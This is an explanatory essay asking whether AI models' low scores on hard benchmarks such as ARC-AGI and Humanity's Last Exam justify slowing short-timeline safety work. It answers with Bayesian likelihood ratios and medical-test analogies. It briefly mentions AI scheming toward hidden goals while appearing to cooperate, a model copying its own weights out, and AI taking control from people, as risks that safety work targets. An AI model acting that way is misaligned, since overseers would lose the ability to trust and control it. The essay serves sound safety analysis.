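# Do unsolved hard benchmarks justify relaxing short-timeline AI safety priorities?

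## What are hard benchmarks and short-timeline priorities?

Hard benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks so difficult that the best AI models fail almost every task when the test comes out. Short-timeline priorities are AI safety work meant to produce results within a few years, in case dangerous systems arrive that soon. People who work on AI safety have to decide how much of their effort to give this work. One argument for giving it less is that dangerous AI must be a long way off if the best models fail tests that ordinary people pass.

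In April 2025, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of reasoning, ran OpenAI's newly released o3 on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The model works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it was the strongest public model ARC Prize had tested. It scored 2.9%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), while members of the public average about 60%. Anyone deciding that spring whether to slow urgent safety work could not have known that the best models would score about 96% on the same test by November 2026. The same question comes up with every new test that models fail.

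In this report, a benchmark is hard if the best models score far below the maximum when it is released. Few benchmarks stay hard. By early 2025, leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that was once difficult for them (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

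A score also needs a human baseline to be compared with, and there is usually more than one to choose from. ARC Prize (2025) published two when it launched ARC-AGI-2. The average participant solved 60% of the tasks. The "human panel" scored 100%, because ARC Prize credited the panel with a task if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The same 3% score by o3 can therefore be compared with either 60% or 100%.

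A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software around the model during a test. The harness controls what information reaches the model, what carries over from one step to the next and which tools the model can use. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness from the developer Poetiq, which has a model check and revise its answers in a loop, raised Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% on ARC-AGI-2 with no change to the underlying model. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a task.

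### The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it for. ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of that ability has to limit how much prior knowledge helps, because a model trained on much of the internet can answer many questions from memory.

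Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the result cell by cell. Grids have at most 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. In a simple task, the rule might be that objects fall, so blocks floating in the first grid lie at the bottom of the second. Solving a task requires no language or facts about the world, only concepts that small children already have, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Every task follows a different rule, which is meant to make memorised answers useless.

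*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists several weaknesses in the design. Entrants in the first public competition, in 2020, had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search, in which a program tries enormous numbers of candidate rules until one fits. Four rounds of competition had reused the same 100 hidden tasks and given out around 10,000 scores on them, which allowed entrants to tune their programs to that set. In late 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 88% using very heavy computing, which left the test little room to measure further progress.

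ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but changed the tasks. The designers removed tasks that brute force had solved, tested candidates on 407 people, and kept only those that at least two people could solve. They also wrote puzzles in which several rules interact. In one, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. People in the study needed 2.7 minutes for an average task. ARC Prize found that the models of early 2025 looked for symmetries and mirror images in such puzzles but failed to treat the rectangles as symbols.

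ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". A player faces a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, and explains how to submit a move, but the model has to discover what counts as winning. In the first level of one published game, the player has three lives but learns this only by losing one. First levels are deliberately easy and serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. In a game labelled vc33, the first level takes fewer than five moves and the sixth takes about fifty.

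ARC Prize designed the games in ARC-AGI-3 to test exploration and goal-finding, which static puzzles leave out. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. Leading models scored below 1% at release, under a scoring rule that also penalises wasted moves. Official scores exclude custom harnesses, and ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains why with a trial. A harness that outside researchers had built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such a score reflects the human ingenuity in the harness more than the generality of the model.

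Throughout the series, ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". It calls the remaining gap a moving target that needs a new version of the test as models improve. This is a sensible way to find out what models lack, but it also means that an unsolved ARC-AGI test will exist for as long as its designers can find any such tasks, whatever else models have learned to do.

### Humanity's Last Exam

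Humanity's Last Exam takes the opposite approach to difficulty, using questions that hardly any human can answer. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it because MMLU and similar tests had saturated. Phan and colleagues presented it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The abstract no longer included the word "final" when the work appeared in *Nature* a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

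Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of them are mathematics. The questions are closed-ended, meaning that each has one short answer that a grader can check. One ecology question describes a small oval bone embedded in the tail muscles of hummingbirds and asks how many paired tendons it supports. Others ask for a translation of an ancient tombstone inscription or for the types of reaction in a chemical cascade. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so the human comparison is a group of specialists, each in their own field, while for ARC-AGI it is anyone willing to try.

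Nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics and graduate-degree holders, submitted questions for the exam and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter, and human reviewers narrowed those down to the final set. Low scores at release were therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected. The organisers also banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction, which was a reasonable precaution but means the exam doesn't cover one of the most feared uses of AI. They wrote that a high score would demonstrate expert performance on questions of this type, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

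### Short timelines and the work they favour

A person's AI timeline is their estimate of how long it will be before AI has truly transformative effects on the world. This definition comes from *Broad Timelines* by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. People tie timelines to a milestone, often the automation of AI research itself. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a January 2025 post by a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines short timelines as AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. In the post's scenario, companies run between ten thousand and a million such AI researchers a year later, and software improves correspondingly fast. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses a similar milestone, fully automated AI research and development, and calls timelines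 short if it comes by the end of 2027, medium for 2035 and long for 2045.

Short timelines are the view that AI capable of causing a catastrophe or automating AI research is likely within a few years. People can plan for this without being confident it will happen. The Apollo researcher asks sceptics only to treat the scenario as plausible, suggesting a probability above 10%, and argues that this is enough to justify making a plan.

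Short-timeline priorities are the safety work that people choose over slower work because it produces results within those few years. The plan in the Apollo post assumes no scientific breakthrough and only somewhat better versions of the tools that existed in January 2025. It sets two minimum requirements for companies. They must secure their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that thieves cannot steal them and the model cannot copy itself out. They must also make sure that the first AI to speed up safety research substantially is not scheming, that is, working towards hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Other short-timeline work includes monitoring what models do inside the companies and, in Forethought's example, writing detailed plans around techniques that are ready to use. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* tells organisers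 to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an impact within two to three years, and to send responses to government consultations.

Forethought's examples of slow work include outreach to school and college students, who need years to reach positions where they can contribute, and support for candidates in state or junior national elections, who may hold more powerful offices later. Another is building a community of AI safety researchers in China. New organisations and long research programmes also take time to start and staff, so a donor who funds one now is betting that there is enough time for it to become useful.

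The division is not strict. Researchers who come together to work on an urgent problem can move on to others if timelines turn out longer, and Forethought points out that some slow work loses value if nobody starts it now. The advice to university groups is urgent but includes a section on finding successors.

### What relaxing would mean, and which question a score answers

"Relaxing" these priorities could mean stopping the work, for example if a company closed the team that monitors its own models. A funder could instead shift part of its budget from monitoring to training programmes for students, which is still safety work but assumes powerful AI will arrive later. Or a company could delay a costly upgrade to the security of its weights until models look more capable. These choices need very different amounts of evidence. A modest doubt about short timelines might justify moving a tenth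 of a budget. Closing the monitoring team would require near certainty that timelines are long, because the company would have no such team if they proved short.

Arguments from benchmarks also tend to conflate three questions: whether today's AI is general, whether general AI is near, and whether dangerous AI is near. A score of 3% on ARC-AGI-2 is most directly evidence about whether today's AI is general. By ARC Prize's definition, it was not general in April 2025, and the foundation headed its post on o3 "AGI remains unsolved". Whether general AI is near depends on how fast the gap is closing, which a single score does not measure.

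Whether dangerous AI is near is a separate question, since the danger may come from particular abilities rather than generality. ARC Prize's own writings are consistent with this. Chollet and colleagues regard current systems as well short of AGI, but still consider a task reliably automatable without new science if the model's training data covers the field well and the task gives feedback that a machine can check. Much of programming meets both conditions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the same paper that reports scores below 1%, the foundation expects AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, and cyberattacks depend on it too. A model could become very good at AI research or cyberattacks and still fail a puzzle that a volunteer finishes in under three minutes.

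## How does the argument from low scores run, and who makes it?

Getting from a low score to a decision about safety work takes several further claims, which people who cite low scores often leave unstated. In full, the argument has six steps:

1. The best models fail a particular test.
2. The test measures a particular ability, such as working out unfamiliar rules from a few examples.
3. An AI system would need that ability to be dangerous.
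4. AI systems will not acquire the ability soon.
5. So dangerous AI is distant.
6. So safety work that pays off within a few years should lose priority.

Step 5 follows if steps 3 and 4 are both true. Steps 1 and 2 are meant to support step 4, but they describe current models, while step 4 is a forecast. Small doubts also add up. Someone who is 90% sure that danger requires the ability and, independently, 90% sure that the ability won't arrive soon can be only 81% sure of both. That leaves a chance of up to 19% that dangerous AI comes soon. In the post on short timelines, the Apollo researcher treated 10% as enough to justify making a plan.

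Step 1 depends on which test is chosen and how testers run it. In ARC Prize's April 2025 tests, o3 at the medium reasoning setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. At the high setting it often returned no answer, and ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard.

Step 2 fails if models lose marks for some reason other than lacking the ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the games that come without instructions. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, according to ARC Prize, the model almost always worked out how a game functioned but then failed to turn what it had learned into a long enough plan. On that account, it would be a mistake to read the low score as showing that the model couldn't make sense of unfamiliar surroundings.

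The later steps have weak points too. An AI system might do great harm without the ability in question. Progress might be fast, or come in jumps. Even if dangerous AI is probably distant, the decision about safety work still depends on how many years away it is and on what happens if the forecast is wrong.

### "Easy for humans, hard for AI"

ARC Prize has based a definition of AGI on the argument's first step. After the preview version of o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave two definitions in an interview with Scientific American, *AI’s Achilles Heel*. One is that an artificial system learns as efficiently as a human. The other is Chollet's, and Kamradt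 added that there is no AGI as long as anyone can still find problems that humans can do and AI cannot.

Under this definition, one unsolved task is enough to rule out AGI, but no number of solved tasks can prove that it has been reached. Kamradt accepted both implications. He said that o3 could do many things better than he could, and called such uneven ability "spiky intelligence". He also denied that success on an ARC test would amount to AGI, because each test covers a narrow domain.

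Whether an AI system counts as AGI under this definition depends on which humans the definition refers to. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Kamradt put the average person's score on ARC-AGI-2 at 66%, a little above the figure ARC Prize gave at the launch. He added that the combined answers of five to ten people would contain a correct solution to every task. So a typical person cannot do about a third of the tasks that count as possible for humans. An AI system that matched a typical person at everything would still fall short of AGI under this definition, because some people could solve puzzles that it could not.

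The definition also doesn't measure how far away AGI is, since designers might find the last task of this kind a week or fifty years before it arrives. ARC Prize itself mostly stops at step 2. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI score was 0.26%, and The Decoder reported that the designers saw this as showing how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. In April 2025, the foundation's website carried a banner stating that new ideas were still needed, which is relevant to step 4 but sets no date. None of this commits ARC Prize to the claim that a system must be adaptable to be dangerous.

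### From "not AGI" to "not soon"

Yarrow Bouchard has made the fullest written case that AGI is not near, including in a series of posts called "Skepticism about near-term AGI". She writes for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much of its money and talent into AI safety. In April 2025 she took o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2 as clear evidence that the best models had far less general intelligence than people. She saw no reason to think that progress would close the gap within five years, and predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. By that autumn she put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%, less than the Green Party's chance of winning the US presidency in 2028.

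As evidence about the speed of progress, Bouchard listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, as scoring 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and argued that nobody could extrapolate from these scores to AGI. Readers disputed some of the figures. One pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models had gone from 0.8% to 4% in about a year, which is more than two doublings, though he thought it unwise to forecast from so few points. Bouchard suggested checking her view against the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which she called the best available measure of progress towards AGI. She admitted that she had no idea how long the test would last, and it lasted well under five years.

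Some of Bouchard's evidence was more casual. She asked OpenAI's o4-mini to choose a word for a game of hangman. The word was "butterfly", but o4-mini told her it had no B. Another reader tried the same game and had no trouble. Bouchard replied that ARC-AGI-2 was the more rigorous evidence.

Bouchard's argument rests only partly on benchmarks, most of which she distrusts. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025), she argued that people had formed an inflated view of AI from abstract tests that had little to do with practical work. She wrote that businesses were not making a profit from generative AI and that investors would eventually notice. She cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. She also cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning,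 in which a model learns by trial and error. Ord estimated that another improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would require a million times as much computing as xAI had used to train Grok 4.

In earlier posts she had mentioned a study in which AI assistants slowed programmers down by 19%, and had said that no language model had produced a new scientific insight. The second point was out of date by July 2026, when Alberto described refuting a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as easy work for the newest models. The survey and the scaling calculation do not depend on any single test, so a model that solved ARC-AGI-2 would not refute them. But they concern whether the current approach can reach AGI, and Bouchard agreed that some other approach eventually would.

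Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that a new approach could go from first conception to working AGI within seven years. A critic replied that language models had gone from a few obscure papers in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in about seven years. Bouchard answered that her view was an intuition formed by watching the field, and cited slower precedents, such as the 41 years between the invention of a key training method and its breakthrough in image recognition. Both sides were choosing precedents, and a probability well below 0.1% needs firmer support than that because it allows almost no chance that the chosen precedent is the wrong one.

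Other writers have also inferred from a failed test that advanced AI is far off. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam, also built the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. The best AI agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, suggests citing this result to anyone who predicts that AI will replace all remote workers within five years. Yet the article also reports that newer models are steadily improving and closing the gap. The speed of that improvement matters more to a five-year prediction than the 2.5% score.

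Alberto is more ambivalent about GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. He holds that there is no AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and he considers AGI still "quite far" off. But in the same post he notes that the previous model, three months older, had scored 0.43%, and that ARC-AGI-3 would be near saturation by the end of 2026 if the trend continued. He also repeats OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model on its own. He wonders whether scores will fall back to near zero on ARC-AGI-4. If they do, anyone who judges by the newest test will think AGI is as far away as before, however much models have improved.

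Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, reach a sceptical conclusion by rejecting step 2. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 38.3% in about a year, and they argue that this showed only that models had improved at that kind of exam question. They write that a student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, but that the same inference fails for a language model. If they are right, low scores on the exam are no better evidence that machines lack intelligence than high scores are that they have it. Their closing remark that talk of superintelligence is science fiction and "a distraction" therefore has to rest on their view that language models have no understanding beneath the words, rather than on the scores.

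### Who says that safety work can wait?

Few people explicitly take the last step, and Bouchard does not. When a critic told her that her case seemed to make safety work less urgent, she replied that how early to prepare was "logically independent" of her claim about timing. The critic thought that almost every reader would draw the conclusion anyway unless she ruled it out. The full argument is therefore worth examining, even though its best-known premises come from people who don't explicitly draw its conclusion.

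Bouchard comes closer in her December post, where she asks effective altruists to rethink their belief in imminent AGI. She had earlier complained that the movement was diverting money from proven global health charities without due diligence. One reader commented that the post could mean either that funders should focus much less on AI because the danger is remote, or that the movement's standards of evidence had slipped. Bouchard replied that both were reasons to re-examine the claims from the beginning, and that the movement might end up allocating its resources much as before.

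Two of her readers debated the spending on AI without relying on benchmark scores. One went further than she did, arguing that the money might do more good in nuclear disarmament or international relations. Someone who thinks that AGI may take decades, and that other catastrophes are fairly likely in the meantime, could reasonably conclude that the movement overspends on AI. The other reader replied that a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade was enough to justify the spending.

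The plainest version of step 6 comes from a separate online debate, in which one participant advised most of the safety field to feel safe investing in infrastructure, movement building and projects lasting ten to twenty years. A critic objected that the advice assumed both that catastrophe would require a single general agent and that companies with useful narrower models would stop pursuing AGI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a milder case. It argues that if people believe AGI is three years away, governments can justify drastic measures, such as nationalising AI laboratories or banning certain large models, that could stifle the research safety requires. More time, it argues, would let researchers and policymakers prepare better. Lawfare adds that the world should still care, so it opposes emergency politics rather than safety work in general.

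US officials made stronger statements after GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that weekend. In the full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted with approval, Sacks argued that leading models had similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking one another, so no company seemed to be pulling away with an AI that improved itself. This argument doesn't depend on low scores, since it would work just as well if every leading model scored 90% on the hardest tests. Sacks did write that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but he cited no test for it, and he warned that the situation could change.

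Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". He promised to explain later, and a critic complained that the only evidence so far was GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, wrote in *The New York Times* that GPT-5's shortcomings made it necessary to rethink government policies and investments. He estimated that AGI was roughly eight to fifteen years away, soon enough that many people would want to start preparing.

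Some people who shared the disappointment remained concerned. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who agreed that AI was not yet smarter than any human. He said the danger still required "real seriousness" because companies were explicitly trying to build such systems.

The order of events also makes it hard to argue that a low score changed US policy. President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. ARC Prize had not yet released ARC-AGI-2. In spring 2026, when leading models scored below 1% on the new ARC-AGI-3, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Officials worried about the model's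 ability to find ways to break into software.

### The argument at its strongest

An advocate can drop the weaker claims and argue that failure can show that general intelligence is absent, even though success doesn't show that it is present. Bouchard explains this asymmetry with chess. If computers could not play chess competently, that would be strong evidence that AGI was not imminent. But IBM's Deep Blue could play at the highest level in the 1990s, and nearly thirty years later AGI had still not arrived. An advocate who argues this way can accept that models pass law exams and write good software, because one failure at something any general intelligence could do is enough to show that they lack general intelligence.

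Bouchard also gives a version of step 3. She defines AGI as a system that at least equals people in how little data it needs to learn, how reliable it is, how well it adapts to new situations and how original its ideas are. She writes that only such a system could plausibly automate all human labour or take over the world. The claim has some force for takeover, because people who were losing control would improvise, cutting off power or changing their procedures in ways that no training data covered. A system that could not learn a simple game without instructions would seem badly equipped to deal with them. One reader objected to the definition, at least for labour, arguing that a system could automate every job while needing more data than a person does.

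In this form, the argument covers AI that takes control from people, not people who use AI to cause harm. It also shows only that current systems lack the ability, so a conclusion about timing still needs a forecast. It loses its evidence whenever models pass the test, so an advocate who relied on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 would have to cite a different failure today. A genuine failure is strong evidence of safety only if a system capable of taking control would almost certainly have passed.

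## If a high score is weak evidence of danger, is a low score weak evidence of safety?

Few people now take a high benchmark score as proof that a model is dangerous, because the model may have seen similar questions in training or the test may require only one narrow skill. A low score is not always equally weak evidence of safety. If it were, we could reject the sceptics' argument without looking at particular tests. The two scores are equally weak evidence when a test has nothing to do with danger, but on other tests either one can be stronger evidence than the other. Estimating two probabilities is enough to tell which.

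### How a test result changes a probability

Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to dangerous AI arriving within three years. This starting figure is their prior. When a test result comes in, they revise it to a new figure, the posterior. To do that, they need to estimate how likely the result was if dangerous AI is coming within three years, and how likely it was if it isn't. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Here a pass means that the best models saturate the test within a year, and a failure means that they don't:

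likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | danger) / P(pass | no danger)

likelihood ratio of a failure = P(failure | danger) / P(failure | no danger)

The bar stands for "given", and "danger" is short for dangerous AI within three years. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, is simplest with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of danger unchanged, a higher ratio raises them, and a lower one reduces them. Doctors use likelihood ratios to interpret medical tests. By one rule of thumb, a ratio between 0.5 and 2 is rarely helpful, and one above 10 or below 0.1 is often conclusive.

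If a pass is equally likely with or without danger, so is a failure. Both likelihood ratios are then exactly 1, and the symmetry claim holds. But it can fail when the two probabilities differ even slightly. Suppose a pass is 99% likely given danger and 90% likely without it. The ratio for a pass is 1.1, which is barely evidence of danger. The ratio for a failure is 1% divided by 10%, or 0.1, which would cut a 30% probability of danger to about 4%.

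What does have to balance is the average. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named this principle in his post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The derivation is short. If danger comes, it comes with either a pass or a failure, so

P(danger) = P(danger and pass) + P(danger and failure)

Each term on the right equals a posterior multiplied by the probability of that result, which gives

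P(danger) = P(danger | pass) × P(pass) + P(danger | failure) × P(failure)

The probability of danger before the test is the average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. If a pass would raise the probability, a failure must lower it, and the rise times the chance of a pass must equal the fall times the chance of a failure. The less likely result therefore causes the larger shift. If a pass is three times as likely as a failure, a failure moves the probability three times as far as a pass does.

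Anyone who was confident that models would fail can take little reassurance when they do, because their estimate of the danger already took the likely failure into account. Suppose someone put the probability of danger at 30% and was 95% sure that models would fail. Even if a pass would have made them certain of danger, a failure can lower their probability only to about 26%.

### Three tests and one prior

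Three invented tests, with made-up estimates, show how far apart the two shifts can be. The prior is 30% each time, so out of 1,000 possible futures, 300 have dangerous AI within three years and 700 do not.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass, given danger | 90% | 32% | 20% |
| Chance of a pass, given no danger | 70% | 28% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a pass | 76% | 29% | 9.5% |
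| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.29 | 1.14 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 36% | 33% | 63% |
| Probability of danger after a failure | 12.5% | 29% | 27% |

Nearly every dangerous system could pass test A, which might cover fairly ordinary programming, but so could many harmless ones. Models pass it in 270 of the 300 dangerous futures and in 490 of the other 700. Of the 760 passes, 270 are in dangerous futures, so a pass raises the probability of danger only from 30% to 36%. Of the 240 failures, only 30 are in dangerous futures, so a failure lowers the probability to 12.5%. A failure is stronger evidence because models rarely fail in dangerous futures but usually pass in both kinds.

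Test B, which might involve identifying birds from recordings of their song, is almost unrelated to danger. A pass moves the probability to 33% and a failure to 29%, so the symmetry claim is roughly right. The test is hard, since models fail it in 71% of futures, but its difficulty doesn't make it better evidence.

Passing Test C requires more ability than the danger threshold, the level of a particular ability at which an AI system could cause or enable severe harm. The test might require a model to produce a major scientific theory unaided, when a much less capable system could already break into a power grid. A pass raises the probability of danger to 63%, because 60 of the 95 futures with a pass are dangerous. But models also fail in 240 of the 300 dangerous futures, and a failure lowers the probability only to 27%. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a pass on this test or to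 take comfort from a failure.

The sceptics need their hard benchmark to resemble test A, but a hard test can be of any of these kinds. Which kind it is depends on whether dangerous systems would pass it, and the evidence for that is the record of dangerous capabilities. Small errors in estimating how often they would pass also matter. If models pass test A in 80% of dangerous futures instead of 90%, a failure lowers the probability of danger to 22%, not 12.5%. Few people could say with confidence whether 80% or 90% is right.

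### Ruling out a disease without confirming it

Doctors routinely use tests like test A, such as the D-dimer blood test for pulmonary embolism. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, usually a blood clot, and it can kill. As the body breaks down clots, it releases fragments called D-dimer into the blood, so people with an embolism almost always have a raised level. Cancer, infection, recent surgery, pregnancy and old age also raise it.

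A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative. *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* (Righini, Robert-Ebadi and Le Gal, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 35 to 40% for one of the main types of D-dimer test.

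Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an embolism and the test's specificity is 40%, the higher figure. The test is positive for 198 of the 200, but also for 480 of the other 800. A positive result raises the probability of an embolism only from 20% to 29%, so the patient still needs a scan. Of the 322 patients who test negative, two have an embolism, a probability of 0.6%, which is low enough for doctors to stop looking. The likelihood ratios are 1.65 for a positive result and 0.025 for a negative one.

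A pass on a benchmark corresponds to a positive test result, and sensitivity is the share of dangerous futures in which models pass. The sceptics' one-way claim, which Bouchard illustrated with chess, is therefore coherent. Critics can't refute her just by pointing out that she treats passes and failures differently.

But the sceptics do need most dangerous systems to pass, and a failure is strong evidence of safety only if that majority is large. For a failure to lower the probability of danger from 30% to 5%, models would have to pass in at least 88% of dangerous futures, even if no harmless system ever passed. If harmless systems pass as often as they do in test A, the figure rises to 96%.

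High sensitivity isn't enough by itself, either. *Interpreting Near‐Threshold Age‐Adjusted D‐Dimer for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department* covers 979 patients. The standard test detected 99.4% of their embolisms, but it was negative for only 4% of the patients who had no embolism. The likelihood ratio of a negative result was therefore 0.15, which is much weaker evidence than a ratio of 0.025. Because there were so few negative results, the margin of error ran from below 0.01 to 0.57. A benchmark that nearly every system passes would have the same weakness, because failures would be rare whether or not danger was close.

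Some medical tests resemble the other two cases. Kernig's sign, a resistance to straightening the knee that doctors check for when they suspect meningitis, appears in about 5% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. Like test B, it doesn't change the probability of disease. When doctors suspect a lung embolism, an ultrasound scan of the legs is closer to test C. It finds a clot in only about half of the patients who have an embolism, but a positive scan is strong evidence because only about 4% of the others test positive.

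The starting probability matters as much as the test. In *Assessing D-dimer test specificity for pulmonary embolism diagnosis in emergency departments*, a study of 1,316 patients, the test detected only 87.4% of embolisms. Yet 97.4% of patients with a negative result had no embolism, mostly because 91.6% of all the patients had none. Likewise, someone who begins with a 2% probability of dangerous AI will still think it very unlikely after AI systems fail a benchmark, whatever the benchmark measures.

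But when an embolism is already likely, doctors don't rely on D-dimer. Righini and colleagues explain that even with a highly sensitive test, a negative result may not safely rule out an embolism in these patients. If 60% of patients had an embolism, about 3.6% of those with a negative result would still have one, six times the percentage at a starting rate of 20%. Similarly, a person who starts at 70% and sees the models fail test A should still put the probability of danger at 44%. People who start with different probabilities can therefore disagree about whether a failure is reassuring, even if they agree about what the test measures.

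Sceptics sometimes show that a test has high sensitivity for one hypothesis, then use it to draw a conclusion about another. An AGI, as Chollet defines it, would pass any test made of tasks that are easy for people, so one genuine failure proves that today's model is not an AGI. But the same failure can be very weak evidence against dangerous AI arriving within three years, because models that fail today may pass next year, and a dangerous system might not be an AGI. Suppose models would be failing the test today in 90% of the futures where danger arrives within three years and in 97% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 0.93, which would lower a 30% probability of danger within three years to 28%.

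### When the absence of evidence counts

A failed test can count in favour of safety, despite the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Yudkowsky's companion post, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, shows why the saying can't be strictly true. If seeing a sign of something would make it more probable, then looking and not seeing the sign must make it less probable. How much less depends on how likely the sign was to appear.

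The saying comes from an argument about boulders. In the 1890s most geologists believed that glaciers had carried stray rocks across England, but Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors. He objected that a glacier should have left a ridge of debris, and asked where it was. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 with the saying, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from an absence when he rejected the theory that the sea had once covered the land, because the sea would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had been found.

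Bell's argument was sound in form, since so wide a flood would almost certainly have left marks that geologists could find. Philosophers of science now explain this in terms of probability. The absence of a sign is strong evidence against an event only if the event would very likely have left a sign that people would find. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the record is often weak evidence that a species was absent. The coelacanth, for example, is a fish missing from the fossil record since the age of the dinosaurs, but one was found alive off South Africa in 1938.

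A low score is therefore evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would need the ability being tested and the test would reveal that ability in a model that had it. The second condition is also a problem for geologists trying to date the beginning of plate tectonics. Blueschist, a rock that forms where one plate slides under another, is absent from the oldest parts of the geological record. Some geologists infer that plates had not yet begun to move, while others suspect that erosion or a hotter, faster-moving crust destroyed the rock. Similarly, a poor harness can hide an ability that a model has, as may have happened to Claude Opus 4.6 in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

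One philosophical defence of the geologists is that treating an uncertain absence as real can give researchers something specific to investigate. That is a good reason for ARC Prize to treat failures as clues to what models lack. But a funder deciding whether danger is distant has to consider how likely the absence is to be real, because an assumption can be useful for research without being probable enough to justify closing a monitoring team.

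A low score can also be uninformative because of how the test was built. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could answer, so low scores at release were almost certain whether dangerous AI was three years away or thirty, and the likelihood ratio was close to 1. The existence of *some* unsolved test is uninformative for the same reason, as long as designers are looking for tasks that models can't do. A test is more useful as evidence once its tasks are fixed and people can track how scores change.

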